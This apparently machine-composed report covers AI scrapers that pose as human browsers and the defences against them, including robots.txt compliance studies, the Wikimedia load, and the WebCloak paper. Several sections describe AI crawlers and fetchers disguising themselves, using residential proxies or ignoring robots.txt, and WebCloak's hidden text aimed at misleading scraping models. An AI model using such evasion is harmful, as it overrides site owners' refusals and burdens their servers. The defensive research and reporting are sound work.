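# AI-driven web scrapers that imitate human browsing, and the defences against them

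## What web crawlers are and what a website can see of them

A web crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically, by following links or working through a list of addresses. A scraper extracts and stores the content of pages, and one program often does both jobs. In *Your site, your rules*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, Lee and Becker describe a bargain that held for 30 years, in which search engines copied pages and sent readers to the sites in return. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, upset that bargain. AI companies collect web text in bulk to train the models, which now also fetch pages to answer questions and operate web browsers to carry out tasks for people.

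Site owners respond to unwanted crawling with bot controls, which are measures that detect, slow, challenge or refuse automated visitors. Many bots identify themselves and are easy to refuse. Others imitate people by sending requests through home internet connections, running real browsers, keeping cookies and using a language model to work through pages. Detecting these bots depends on the traces their visits leave on the site.

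The simplest control is robots.txt, a public text file in which a site lists the paths that all crawlers, or particular ones, should stay away from. The file does not detect crawlers. Obeying it is voluntary, and crawlers differ widely in whether they do. Fox (2026), in *Complete Reference On Allowing & Blocking LLM Crawlers*, reports that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have said they will follow a shared entry in the file that refuses AI training, so owners need not name each company's crawler. She expects it to become an industry standard in early 2027. Anthropic began recognising a signal of this kind on 30 October 2026.

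### What the bots come for

*FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of how to recognise AI visitors to websites, sorts AI bots into four groups by purpose. One group is training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot and Anthropic's ClaudeBot, which collect text for building future models. Another is search crawlers, such as OAI-SearchBot and Claude-SearchBot, which build an index that AI search services use to answer questions.

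Fetchers and browsing agents act for a particular person, often while that person waits. A fetcher, such as ChatGPT-User, Claude-User or Perplexity-User, retrieves a page because someone has just asked a chatbot a question. OpenAI warns site owners that robots.txt rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a user triggers the request, and Google says its user-triggered fetchers generally ignore the file for the same reason. A browsing agent is a language model that operates a web browser to carry out a task described in plain words, such as booking a flight. It clicks, types and submits forms as well as reading pages. Examples include ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome, and Meta's Muse, which launched in September 2026.

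Some bots fit more than one of these groups. Googlebot crawls for both search indexing and AI training, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Year in Review* (2025), and OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes if a site allows both of its crawlers. In the classification that Cloudflare adopted in July 2026, Lee and Becker group fetchers and browsing agents as "Agent" because both visit a site to do a task for someone. A more basic difficulty for detection is that nothing in a page request shows what the bot's operator will do with the copy. Site owners know that GPTBot collects training text, for example, only from OpenAI's own statements.

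### What the bots run on

A bot's purpose is separate from its technology. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026) divides bots by the software they run, which determines what they can do on a page.

The most basic bots are plain HTTP programs. Tools such as cURL, wget and Scrapy request pages over HTTP, the protocol browsers use, but without running a browser. They receive a page's HTML, the marked-up text that a server sends, but cannot run JavaScript, the code that a page sends for the browser to execute. A page that builds its content with JavaScript may therefore reach them nearly empty. Bulk collection relies on these programs because they need very little computing power. Fayolle and colleagues place GPTBot and ChatGPT-User in this class.

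Scripted browsers are real browsers controlled by a program. Frameworks such as Selenium, Puppeteer and Playwright let an operator write a sequence of clicks, scrolls and form entries, which the browser performs, running JavaScript as it would for a person. The bot often gets stuck when a page presents something the script's writer did not foresee, such as a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to separate people from programs).

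A browser controlled by a language model can adapt to surprises such as a moved button or an unexpected pop-up. Most such systems use the same automation frameworks but replace the fixed script with a loop, which Wang and colleagues describe. The software sends the model the current state of the page, as text showing its underlying structure, an annotated screenshot, or both. The model chooses an action, a tool carries it out in the browser, and the software sends back the new state of the page. This process is slow. On a test site that Wang and colleagues built, seven browsing agents typically needed up to three minutes for a task such as booking a flight or shopping, and one took as long as ten. A plain HTTP program could fetch a great many pages in that time, so language-model browsers make most sense where a page resists simpler tools or where the visitor has to do something on it.

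### What one request gives away

When a person or a crawler opens a product page in an online shop, the shop first receives an IP address, the network address to which it must send its reply. Public records show which organisation holds that address, so the shop can usually tell a data centre from a household's internet provider and estimate the country. But an address identifies only a connection, and one operator may control thousands of them. Residential proxies relay traffic through home connections, so that requests appear to come from households.

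Next, the client begins a handshake in TLS, the protocol that nearly all sites use to encrypt web traffic. The client's first message is unencrypted and lists the protocol versions, ciphers and extensions it supports. The contents and order of that list depend on the client's software, so programs that share a networking library tend to send the same message, which differs from Chrome's. A TLS fingerprint is a short code that condenses this message, and the common format is JA4.

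Once the connection is up, the client sends its request with a set of headers. One header, the user agent, contains the browser and operating system, or the name of the bot, but the client can put anything in it. If the user agent names Chrome but the handshake matches a scripting library, the website can tell that the user agent is false.

The headers also carry any cookies that the site set earlier. The site can send a session cookie with its first reply, a token that the browser stores and returns with each later request. The site can then link these requests to one visit or one logged-in account, even if the network address changes. A client that never returns its cookies looks like a new visitor with each request.

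Every client reveals this much, including cURL, but the remaining information requires a browser. JavaScript on the page reads attributes of the browser and device, such as screen size, installed fonts, plugins, software versions and the number of processor cores. Together these make up the browser fingerprint. A plain HTTP program returns none of them, which is suspicious if it claims to be Chrome. Once the visitor interacts with the page, scripts can also record when each key is pressed and released, how the page scrolls and what path the pointer takes. Wang and colleagues derived 418 features from browser attributes and 50 from behaviour.

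Each bot control draws on some part of this sequence:

| Bot control | What it reads |
|---|---|
| robots.txt | Nothing; the crawler reads the file and its operator decides |
| Address blocklists | Network address and its past record |
| Rate limits (caps on requests from one source) | Number of requests over time, usually per network address |
| TLS fingerprinting | Opening message of the encrypted handshake |
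| User-agent filtering | The name in the request headers |
| Session checks | Cookies |
| Browser fingerprinting | Attributes that JavaScript collects, often compared with the headers |
| Behaviour checks | Typing, scrolling and pointer events |
| CAPTCHAs | The answer to a puzzle; Google's reCAPTCHA also weighs cursor movements, cookies and device history |
| Proof-of-work | The result of a calculation that the visitor's machine must perform |

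These controls differ in when a site can apply them as well as in what they examine. The site receives a visitor's address, handshake and headers before it sends any content, so it can refuse the visitor on those grounds with little work. It can read browser attributes only after serving at least a page of code, and it can observe behaviour only later still. A scraper that takes only one page may never produce enough pointer movement for the site to judge.

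### Declared and disguised bots

A declared bot identifies its operator. OpenAI gives each of its crawlers a distinct user agent and publishes the network addresses they use. Anthropic also publishes a list of addresses. Any program can copy a user agent, so a request that uses the name ClaudeBot but comes from an address outside Anthropic's list deserves suspicion. Some browsing agents also identify themselves. In March 2026, Google introduced the user agent Google-Agent for agents that run on its own machines. Web Bot Auth, a proposed standard under which bots sign their requests cryptographically, offers stronger proof of identity than a name or an address.

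A disguised bot presents itself as an ordinary browser. The simplest kind is an HTTP program that sends Chrome's user agent, which gets it past any filter that only checks for bot names. More elaborate bots run a real browser through a residential IP address, so their address, handshake and headers all resemble those of a person browsing from home.

Browsing agents make a human-like appearance hard to interpret, because many of them look like people without anyone having intended to deceive. Wang and colleagues point out that many run on Chromium, the open-source base of Chrome, and so send a generic user-agent string. When an agent runs on its user's own computer, its requests also come from that user's home connection. An online shop then cannot use the address and user-agent string to distinguish the agent from its owner, or either of them from a scraper imitating them to copy the catalogue.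 The shop may want to serve the agent, which could be about to buy something, and refuse the scraper, but these two signals don't show what each was sent to do.

A website can also mistake requests made on a customer's behalf for scraping. Muse works from a virtual machine in the cloud. *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in a sample of Muse's traffic examined by the bot-detection company DataDome, 99.3% of requests came from cloud and content-delivery infrastructure, and 8.9% went to sensitive pages such as forms, logins and payment. A shop that blocked all data-centre traffic to stop scrapers would also block the requests Muse makes for customers.

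### How much traffic is automated

Published estimates of the automated share of web traffic range from about a third to nearly three fifths, and much of the difference comes from what is counted. Cloudflare has the widest view of this traffic, since more than 20% of the web sits behind its network. TechnologyChecker's *What Percentage of Internet Traffic Is Bots?* (2026) uses Cloudflare's public data and puts bots at 35.49% of all HTTP requests in the third quarter of 2026, up from 30.13% a year earlier. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, put the automated share at 57.5% in June 2026, according to Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026), but his figure covers only requests for web pages. When a person opens a page, the browser also requests images, style sheets and scripts, often dozens of files, while a simple crawler may request only the HTML. Counting every request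 therefore probably inflates the human share, and counting only pages gives a better idea of who is reading.

Others count visitors, or measure a narrower part of the web. Packer (2026), in *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)*, found that 44% of 9.8 million visitors over 30 days to late November were bots. His detection service detects only clients that run JavaScript, so it misses the plain HTTP programs. It is also two months old and has a few dozen customers, most of whom presumably signed up because bots were a problem for them. Imperva's *Bad Bot Report 2026* (2026) puts the bot share at more than 53% for 2025, but Imperva is a security firm, and the traffic it defends includes the login pages and checkouts where abuse is concentrated.

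AI-related bots make up perhaps a tenth of web traffic. Known Agents' *The Agentic Web Index*, which covers more than 5,000 websites, attributes 35% of visits to bots and classes 28% of those bot visits as AI-related, or just under 10% of all visits. *AI bots now account for 13% of all web traffic* (Benjamin, 2026) reports that the device-detection company 51Degrees put the share at 13% in September 2026. Using Cloudflare's third-quarter data, TechnologyChecker found that 47.62% of AI crawling was for training, 38.86% came from mixed-purpose crawlers, 8.26% was for search and 3.66% was for fetching at a user's request.

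Browsing agents still account for a small share of web traffic. Packer counted them at 0.2% of visitors, or about one in 300 once he excluded other bots. DataDome recorded 58.2 million requests from them in September, while AI bots of all kinds sent its customers nearly 25 billion requests over the whole quarter. But requests from agents are rising fast. Rijo (2026) reports in *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* that, on sites protected by the security company HUMAN, agent requests in October were 2.6 times their September level, and Muse alone sent 59% of them. Most published tests of detectors against browsing agents date from the first half of 2026, before Muse existed.

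All of these counts depend on recognising the bot. TechnologyChecker noticed that Cloudflare's automated share jumped by about two percentage points on a single day in late September, in several unrelated countries at once, and suspects a change in classification rather than in traffic. The AI figures are even more vulnerable to misclassification. Cloudflare's *Glossary* explains that its AI category relies on a list of known user-agent names, so it leaves out a scraper that sends Chrome's user agent. If Cloudflare's other checks also miss the scraper, Cloudflare counts it as a person.

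## Scraping for model training and what it costs websites

Training a large language model takes terabytes of text, and the web is a cheap and plentiful source. A trained model lacks information about events after its training data ends, and it sometimes produces false statements that sound confident. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy, in which developers link the model to a large database of web content and base its answers on the results of searching it. A developer can collect a training set once, but this database needs continual updating, so its crawlers return to pages they have already copied.

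Image generators need pictures in similar quantities. Some public image datasets, such as LAION-5B, contain only web addresses, so each developer who uses one has to download the pictures from the original sites. Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, holds 144 million openly licensed files and attracts a lot of this traffic.

Many sites now refuse AI crawlers, often hoping to charge a licence fee. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tracked the robots.txt files of 40,455 popular websites from October 2022 to October 2024. By the end, 12–14% of the largest sites and 8–10% of the others completely barred at least one AI crawler. But 484 sites had lifted restrictions on OpenAI's GPTBot since August 2023, many of them owned by publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, such as Condé Nast and Dotdash Meredith.

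When a website refuses a developer's crawler, the developer can pay for access, do without the content, buy a copy from a data supplier, or send a crawler that the site will not recognise. Some developers and suppliers have a motive to hide their crawlers because doing so avoids both the fee and the refusal. Refusing crawlers can hurt the site too. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, researchers at Rutgers and Wharton found that news publishers who blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks, and the loss also appeared in data on human browsing.

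### Whether crawlers obey robots.txt

Kim and colleagues, at Duke University, ran a controlled experiment to test whether bots obey robots.txt files. They had logs of 3.9 million requests to 36 university websites over 40 days in early 2025, in which 130 bots gave a recognisable name. On one of these sites, chosen because bots visited it heavily, they changed the robots.txt file every two weeks. The original file closed off only three minor paths. In the next version they asked all bots to wait 30 seconds between requests, in another they confined most bots to one section of the site, and in the strictest they barred most bots from every page. At the university's request, they exempted eight crawlers, including Googlebot and Microsoft's bingbot, from the restrictions in the two strictest versions.

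For the 30-second rule, the researchers measured the share of gaps between a bot's requests that were at least 30 seconds long, and for the stricter rules, the share of requests that went to permitted pages. Under the total ban, the only permitted page was robots.txt itself.

| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | Total ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI assistants (such as ChatGPT-User) | 91.0% | 13.1% | 100% |
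| AI search crawlers | 89.5% | 67.3% | 34.8% |
| AI data scrapers (such as GPTBot) | 56.0% | 35.2% | 77.1% |
| Search-optimisation crawlers | 64.5% | 83.2% | 63.9% |
| Search engine crawlers | 77.7% | 36.5% | 18.6% |
| Headless browsers | 3.6% | 27.8% | 1.1% |
| Average over all types, including three not shown | 61.8% | 31.4% | 26.1% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to comply with stricter rules. The averages support this, but the figures for the 30-second delay overstate compliance. Many bots already waited that long between requests before the rule existed, and a bot that made only one request counted as compliant. GPTBot slowed measurably after the rule appeared, while ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and PerplexityBot showed no significant change.

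The total ban is a better test, because few bots would fetch nothing but robots.txt by chance. GPTBot, ClaudeBot, Amazonbot and ChatGPT-User all complied fully. PerplexityBot complied in 20% of its requests, Apple's Applebot in 4% and ByteDance's Bytespider in 3%. The low average for search engine crawlers, 18.6%, is harder to interpret. Kim and colleagues give individual results for five of these crawlers. Four scored above 90% and the other scored 36%, so crawlers outside that list must have lowered the average, possibly including some that the university had exempted.

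Headless browsers, which run without a visible window, ignored the ban almost entirely. Kim and colleagues think most of them are scrapers that do not use a known bot name. Headless browsers are the experiment's closest equivalent to disguised bots, since a scraper that sends an ordinary browser's user agent would not have appeared among the 130 named bots.

During each of the two strictest periods, 15 of 47 bots never fetched robots.txt, the file that sets out a site's rules for crawlers. On three other university sites, fewer than 40% of the AI assistants and AI search crawlers rechecked the file within a week. After a site adds a new refusal, even a cooperative crawler may therefore take some time to read it.

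Liu and colleagues, at the University of California San Diego and the University of Chicago, found greater compliance in a smaller test. They built two websites, one with a robots.txt file that barred all crawlers and the other with one that barred AI crawlers by name, and recorded which crawlers visited between September 2024 and March 2025. Nine AI crawlers visited unprompted. Seven complied, including GPTBot, ClaudeBot and Applebot. Bytespider fetched robots.txt but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it. The two groups' results agree on most crawlers that both observed. Applebot is the main exception, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

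In a separate experiment in November 2024, Liu and colleagues asked chatbots to open the two sites. The fetchers built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant both read robots.txt and stopped. The team then tested third-party apps from ChatGPT's store. These apps used 23 different crawlers of their own, of which only one fetched robots.txt correctly and obeyed it, and 20 never requested it. A large company's policy for its own crawler evidently did not apply to services that others built on its product.

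More recent figures come from TollBit, which sells content licensing and bot monitoring and so stands to gain if site owners stop trusting robots.txt. According to PPC Land, TollBit found that in the first half of 2026 about 15% of the AI page fetchers it identified on European sites reached pages those sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot (from the search company You.com) each reached disallowed pages on nearly half of the European sites that had barred it by name. These figures do not cover training crawlers.

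Much of the apparent decline in ChatGPT-User's compliance with robots.txt may come from a change of policy. In both academic experiments, ChatGPT-User complied with a total ban when it fetched the file. On 9 December 2025, OpenAI removed from its documentation the commitment that this fetcher would follow robots.txt. TollBit counts every request for a disallowed page as a bypass, whatever the operator has promised, so its figure combines requests that break an operator's commitment with requests that OpenAI says robots.txt may not govern. Anthropic, by contrast, says that all three of its bots follow robots.txt, including its fetcher, Claude-User.

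TollBit also found that 9% of European sites barred Claude-User and 13% barred Perplexity-User, compared with 26% for each in North America. A fetcher that few sites have barred has few chances to break a rule, so a low count of bypasses is weak evidence that newer fetchers follow sites' rules.

### Owners who cannot refuse

Many people whose work AI companies collect have no practical way to use robots.txt. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists, most of them professionals, and found that 59% had never heard of it. More than 97% wanted some way to block crawlers. Among those who learned about robots.txt from the survey, 75% said they would probably use it, but 77% doubted that AI companies would respect it.

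The researchers also examined 1,182 artists' websites. More than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only the paid version of Wix let artists edit robots.txt directly, and none of the Wix customers had done so. Squarespace offered a single switch that added refusals for ten AI crawlers to the file, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on. These figures probably differ from the survey answers because artists were unaware of the options and the services explained them poorly. Squarespace, for example, told customers that their sites would not be scanned for AI training, although the switch only changed robots.txt.

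A site can also have its server refuse the crawler. Liu and colleagues visited the 10,000 most popular websites, identifying first as an ordinary browser and then as two Anthropic crawlers. 14% of the sites blocked the crawlers. They also tested Cloudflare's one-click blocking option, which at the time refused 17 AI user agents. Of the 1,875 popular Cloudflare sites whose setting they could determine, 5.7% had enabled it in October 2024.

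Blocking crawlers by name has two serious weaknesses. Googlebot and Apple's Applebot serve both search and AI training, so blocking them may remove a site from search results, and an owner who wants to refuse only the training has to rely on an entry in robots.txt. Blocking by name also penalises operators who are open about their crawling and does not stop those who disguise it.

### The cost to Wikimedia

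The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia and Commons, reported that the bandwidth used to download images, video and other media from its sites grew by 50% from January 2024 to April 2025 (Mueller, Danis and Lavagetto, 2025, *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects*). It attributes most of the growth to programs that collect pictures from Commons for AI models.

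Bots cost the foundation more per page than readers do because they request more pages that have no copy stored nearby. When several people in a region read the same article, a nearby data centre keeps a copy and serves it cheaply. A page that nobody has opened for some time has to come from a core data centre, which takes more resources. People mostly read the same popular articles, while crawlers also request pages that hardly anyone visits. Bots made up about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the expensive traffic that reached the core data centres.

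The foundation's engineers noticed the problem because only a small part of that expensive traffic ran JavaScript as a browser would. A scraper that uses a real browser also runs JavaScript, so this method would miss it, which is one reason to treat 65% as a minimum.

The extra load also leaves less room for surges of readers. When former US president Jimmy Carter died in December 2024, his English Wikipedia page had 2.8 million views in a day, and many people played a 90-minute video of his 1980 debate with Ronald Reagan. Network traffic doubled, and for about an hour some of Wikimedia's connections filled up and pages loaded slowly for some users. Mueller and colleagues say the foundation could normally have absorbed such a surge, but scrapers were already using much of its spare capacity. Crawlers also went through Wikimedia's bug tracker and code-review system, and engineers repeatedly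 had to block them to keep the sites usable.

Wikimedia may be partly to blame. When *The Signpost*, Wikipedia's community newspaper, reprinted the post, team member HaeB pointed out that the foundation offers bulk downloads of Wikipedia's text but had not provided one for Commons media in over a decade. Anyone who wanted a large, current collection of the images had to fetch them from the live site. Mueller agreed that bulk downloads could help researchers and developers, but replied that bots also scraped material that was already available in bulk. She suggested that companies would rather use one tool for every website than a special method for Wikimedia. If she is right, better downloads would only partly reduce the load.

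In 2025 the foundation discovered that it had been counting many disguised bots as people. Its figures for human visits had risen sharply in May and June, with much of the increase coming from Brazil. According to heise online's *Wikipedia*, a news report on the case, the foundation updated its detection systems and recalculated its figures for March to August. It found that much of the extra traffic came from bots that seemed designed to avoid detection. Without them, human visits were about 8% lower than in the same months of 2024. The error had hidden this fall from the foundation, which relies on readers for donations and volunteers.

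The Pew Research Center counts more than 88 billion Wikipedia page views by bots in 2025. Disguised scraping continued into 2026. *Dr Strangebot*, on Wikimedia Phabricator, summarises a talk at that year's Wikimedia hackathon about scrapers that reach the sites through residential proxies and ignore Wikimedia's policies and robots.txt.

In Wikimedia's most recent account, dated 5 October 2026, Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, reports that the foundation traced millions of automated requests to AI agents from OpenAI, which crawled millions of pages and made hundreds of thousands of data queries. The foundation thinks this traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May of the Wikidata Query Service, which people use to search its database of structured facts. It also complained about the staff time spent finding the activity, and asked AI companies to run their systems so that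 nonprofit sites can easily identify them.

### Smaller projects

Volunteer projects face the same traffic with fewer servers and people. In April 2025, scrapers overloaded the wiki of OpenWrt, a free operating system for home routers. In *Wiki under heavy load by new wave of scrapers*, Jonglez (2025) told the project's administrators that the requests came from a huge number of home addresses, mostly in Brazil. The requests' user agents looked plausible at a glance, but some listed software that almost nobody uses now, such as Windows 98 and Internet Explorer 6. Jonglez found the traffic extremely difficult to limit or block because no single address stood out.

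A few months earlier, Linux Weekly News, a small news site, had reported that AI scrapers were slowing it down for all its readers. heise online's *AI scrapers strain Wikipedia* compares the effect to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a site with requests until it can no longer respond properly. Other projects, including the code-hosting site Codeberg, have put a computational puzzle called Anubis in front of their pages. For operators of this size, the time volunteers spend finding and blocking scrapers can matter as much as the bandwidth.

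### Who sends the disguised traffic

Website operators often blame "AI scrapers" or "LLM companies" for disguised traffic, but they can rarely trace it to whoever ordered it. A developer may buy data from a supplier that rents connections from a proxy service. The proxy service then relays the requests through, for example, a household in Brazil. The operator sees only the household's IP address, and the household may not know that its connection is being used.

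Jonglez was "pretty certain" that AI companies were paying for the home connections used to reach OpenWrt. The only direct evidence he offered was a forum post by someone who described collecting AI training data through residential proxies. The timing and the Brazilian addresses resemble what Wikimedia saw a few weeks later, so the same proxy networks may have carried both waves of traffic. But a proxy network can serve many customers, so even a shared network would not reveal who was behind the traffic. The 2025 Wikimedia post does not name the companies behind its traffic either.

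The purpose of the scraping is also uncertain. AI development is a likely cause of much of the growth in traffic since 2024, because the growth coincides with the demand for training data and bulk downloads of images fit that purpose well. But any particular wave of requests could have come from a search company, price tracker or data broker, since they collect web pages too.

Some bots also impersonate well-known crawlers by using their names. To find them, Kim and colleagues looked for bot names with more than 90% of their requests coming from one organisation's network and a few from elsewhere. They found 18 such names, including Googlebot and GPTBot. Unexpected networks sent 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 requests and 381 of the 15,132 from Baiduspider, a Chinese search crawler. These shares are too small to explain the disobedience in their experiment. They may also be lower than on other sites,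 because Duke's filters had probably removed many impostors before the researchers saw the logs.

Petrillo and Müller say in *Bot Traffic at Wikimedia*, a presentation to internet engineers, that large companies do not always know what their own crawlers are doing, and that several teams in one company may collect the same data.

#### Cloudflare and Perplexity

The best-known public accusation against a named company came on 4 August 2025, when Cloudflare said that the AI search company Perplexity was disguising its crawlers. Some Cloudflare customers had complained that Perplexity still obtained their pages after they disallowed its two declared bots in robots.txt and blocked them at the server. To test this, Cloudflare bought new domains that no search engine had indexed, barred all bots from them and asked Perplexity about them. Perplexity answered with details of the pages' contents.

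Cloudflare reported that when a site blocked Perplexity's declared bots, further requests arrived with the user agent of Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published list. It estimated that this disguised crawler made 3 to 6 million requests a day, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared bots. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots. In the same test, ChatGPT's fetcher read robots.txt and stopped.

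Perplexity called the post a sales pitch and said Cloudflare had confused it with someone else. By its account, the 3 to 6 million requests came from BrowserBase, a company that rents automated browsers to many customers, and Perplexity used that service for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page to answer a person's question differs from crawling, and that a site should treat such a request like a visit from that person.

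The test pages are Cloudflare's strongest evidence. Hardly anyone else had a reason to visit them, and their contents appeared in Perplexity's answers, so Perplexity must have obtained them despite the refusal. Perplexity's argument about user requests might justify this, but does not contradict it. The estimate of several million requests a day is weaker evidence because it depends on whether Cloudflare correctly distinguished Perplexity's traffic from that of other BrowserBase customers. Cloudflare also sells protection against such bots, so it had a commercial interest in making the accusation.

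#### Wikimedia and OpenAI

Wikimedia's attribution of the 2026 traffic to OpenAI is less certain than some headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) notes that the foundation says it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents and that their requests "may have contributed" to the outage. The foundation found no evidence that the agents had compromised its systems or data. OpenAI did not dispute the findings. Business Standard's *OpenAI's agents possibly tied to data service disruption in May* (2026) reports that the company thanked Wikimedia for the details and said it was working with the foundation to analyse the activity. OpenAI's involvement is therefore likely, and a link to the outage is possible. The foundation's findings provide no evidence on whether OpenAI wanted the pages for training.

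### Lawsuits over technical barriers

Liu and colleagues counted more than thirty copyright lawsuits over generative AI in 2025. Most are about whether developers may copy the works at all. A smaller group is about how the scraper gained access, and in those cases it matters a great deal whether the website only asked scrapers to stay out or tried to block them.

In the United States, scraping pages that anyone can open is generally not hacking. In 2022 a federal appeals court held that hiQ Labs, which collected public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the main federal law against computer intrusion. Website owners have since turned to a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works.

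Robots.txt does not appear to count as such a measure. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated the section by ignoring its robots.txt files. He compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass, which does not control access to the lawn. The ruling did not settle whether the law protects rate limits, CAPTCHAs and other controls that obstruct visitors.

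Two lawsuits from late 2025 concern whether getting past defences against scrapers breaks the law. In October, Reddit sued Perplexity and three companies that supply scraped data or proxies: SerpApi, Oxylabs and AWMProxy. Reddit alleged that the suppliers had got past Google's defences to copy Reddit posts from Google's search results, and that Perplexity had bought data from at least one of them. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. In December, Google sued SerpApi for circumventing SearchGuard, the system that protects its search results from bots. SerpApi says it supplies only information that anyone can see in a browser without logging in. Neither court had ruled on the question by the end of 2025.

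Reddit's test resembles Cloudflare's and shares a limitation. A planted post can show that its contents reached Perplexity, but identifying the supplier that took the post from Google requires further evidence, such as contracts or server records. A website owner cannot get these from its own logs, but a lawsuit can compel companies to hand them over.

A legal win for website owners could also affect scrapers that have nothing to do with AI. In Techdirt in June 2026, Tori Noble concedes that AI bots can slow sites down or take them offline, but argues for keeping public pages open to automated access. Journalists use it to investigate discrimination, the Internet Archive to preserve old pages, and shoppers to compare prices. A court that treats every bot control as a legally protected barrier would expose those users to the same claims as a company that disguises its scrapers.

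## How crawlers explore a site, and the decoys that slow them

Unlike lawsuits, technical defences can act before a scraper has copied the pages, while it is still exploring the site. Before copying a shop's catalogue, a crawler has to learn which pages exist, how they are built and which part of each page holds the product, the price and the picture. Security researchers call this stage reconnaissance. The crawler finds pages by following links from the home page or by reading a sitemap, a file in which many sites list their pages for search engines. Googlebot explores sites in the same way, so this activity alone does not show that a crawler is unwelcome.

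While exploring a site, a crawler depends on information the site supplies. The site can therefore add links to worthless pages, respond slowly, or write its pages so that browsers display them correctly but extraction programs misread them.

Extraction traditionally relies on fixed rules. A programmer finds that the price on a site's pages always sits inside an HTML element with a certain name, and writes a rule that copies the element's contents. The rule takes almost no computing power to run, but it fits only one site and stops working when the site renames the element. The site may do this as part of an ordinary redesign, or to deliberately break scrapers through code obfuscation, which scrambles a page's HTML. A language model can recognise a price from its meaning and surroundings, so a change of name matters much less.

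### How well language models scrape

Li, Qiu and colleagues report the most detailed measurements in *WebCloak*, a paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They saved 237 pages from 50 popular sites, including Amazon, Airbnb and IMDb, and marked the 10,895 pictures that belonged to the main content. They asked scrapers to return the address of every picture. The saved copies gave every scraper the same pages but left out defences that act on live connections, such as rate limits.

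The researchers tested 32 scrapers of three types. Some were chatbots that wrote a conventional scraping program from a plain-language request. Others were crawlers, such as Crawl4AI, that simplify each page and use a model to pick out the data. The rest were browsing agents, such as Browser-Use. In a first trial on five pages, 84% of the scrapers extracted several correct images. The best of each type then worked through the whole collection. Crawl4AI found 71% of the pictures, a script written by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 65% and Browser-Use found 60%. Between 79% and 89% of the addresses each one returned were correct.

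These tools also require little skill. In a very small sample, five novices who used them took one and a half to four minutes per site, while five scraping experts who wrote their own code took about 31 minutes. *Beyond BeautifulSoup* (2026), a benchmark of what everyday users can scrape, found that they could often finish a job with one prompt and fewer than five changes. On static sites, an ordinary script could still be simpler and faster.

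Li and colleagues tested models that have all since been superseded, so the success rates probably understate what current models can do. Agents that worked only from screenshots usually got lost after a few steps, but that result rests partly on Claude 3.5 and is likely out of date.

Most of the scrapers relied on ordinary software to strip down each page before the model read it, and a defender could exploit that step. They needed it because the average page in the collection ran to 332,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, and GPT-4o could take in only 128,000 at once. The software kept elements such as links and image tags, and the model received only what was left. Some models could already read longer texts, but sending a whole page costs more, so this step probably remains common.

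### Pages altered for machines

Li and colleagues' defence, WebCloak, interferes with both the stripping of the page and the model's reading of it. For each visit, it gives the page's image tags random names and encodes the image addresses, so the stripping software finds no images to keep. A script in the visitor's browser then restores the images on screen. WebCloak also surrounds each image with text that is hidden from people but readable by the model, such as a claim that the image is only a placeholder or that site policy forbids copying it.

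With WebCloak in place, none of the three leading scrapers recovered any pictures. The paper's headline result is a fall from 88.7% to 0%, but the 88.7% comes from 27 pages the researchers chose because scrapers did best on them. Without the defence, the scrapers found 54–63% of the pictures across the full collection, somewhat less than in the earlier round of measurements.

The researchers used the same 27 pages to compare WebCloak with simpler methods. The figures are the share of pictures that each scraper found:

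| Version of the page | Script by Gemini 2.5 Pro | Crawl4AI | Browser-Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 95.3% | 77.7% |
| All code scrambled | 0% | 95.3% | 74.6% |
| Content loaded later by JavaScript | 0% | 89.8% | 74.3% |
| Image tags renamed in one fixed way | 9.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Plain warnings addressed to AI | 81.8% | 80.5% | 57.8% |
| WebCloak | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Scrambling the code stopped the script but hardly affected the other two scrapers, which read the page after the browser unscrambles it. Fixed renaming did almost as well as WebCloak until the researchers let the scrapers adapt to it. The script-writing model then recovered 52.3% of the pictures from pages with fixed names, but only 0.13% from pages with WebCloak's changing names. Even when the researchers explained both layers of WebCloak to the scrapers, none recovered more than 1.6%.

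The conference's reviewers doubted that WebCloak offered much advantage over standard defences such as code obfuscation. The comparison favours WebCloak over obfuscation, which failed against two of the three scrapers. Fixed renaming performs more like WebCloak, but WebCloak better resists scrapers that adapt. Li and colleagues intend the system to stop scraping by novice and intermediate users and do not claim that it would stop a well-funded expert.

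WebCloak applies to every visitor, so it does not need to detect scrapers first, but any slowdown also affects everyone. Renaming the tags takes the server 13 milliseconds per page. Writing the hidden text takes a model about three minutes per page, so the method suits pages that seldom change. Files grew by about a fifth. Li and colleagues call the effect on loading negligible, and the 35 people who compared five protected pages with the originals hardly noticed any delay. But in Chrome on a Mac, the largest item on the page appeared 4.5 seconds later than on the original, compared with about one second later on Windows. The team that designed WebCloak ran all these tests, and an independent group might get different results.

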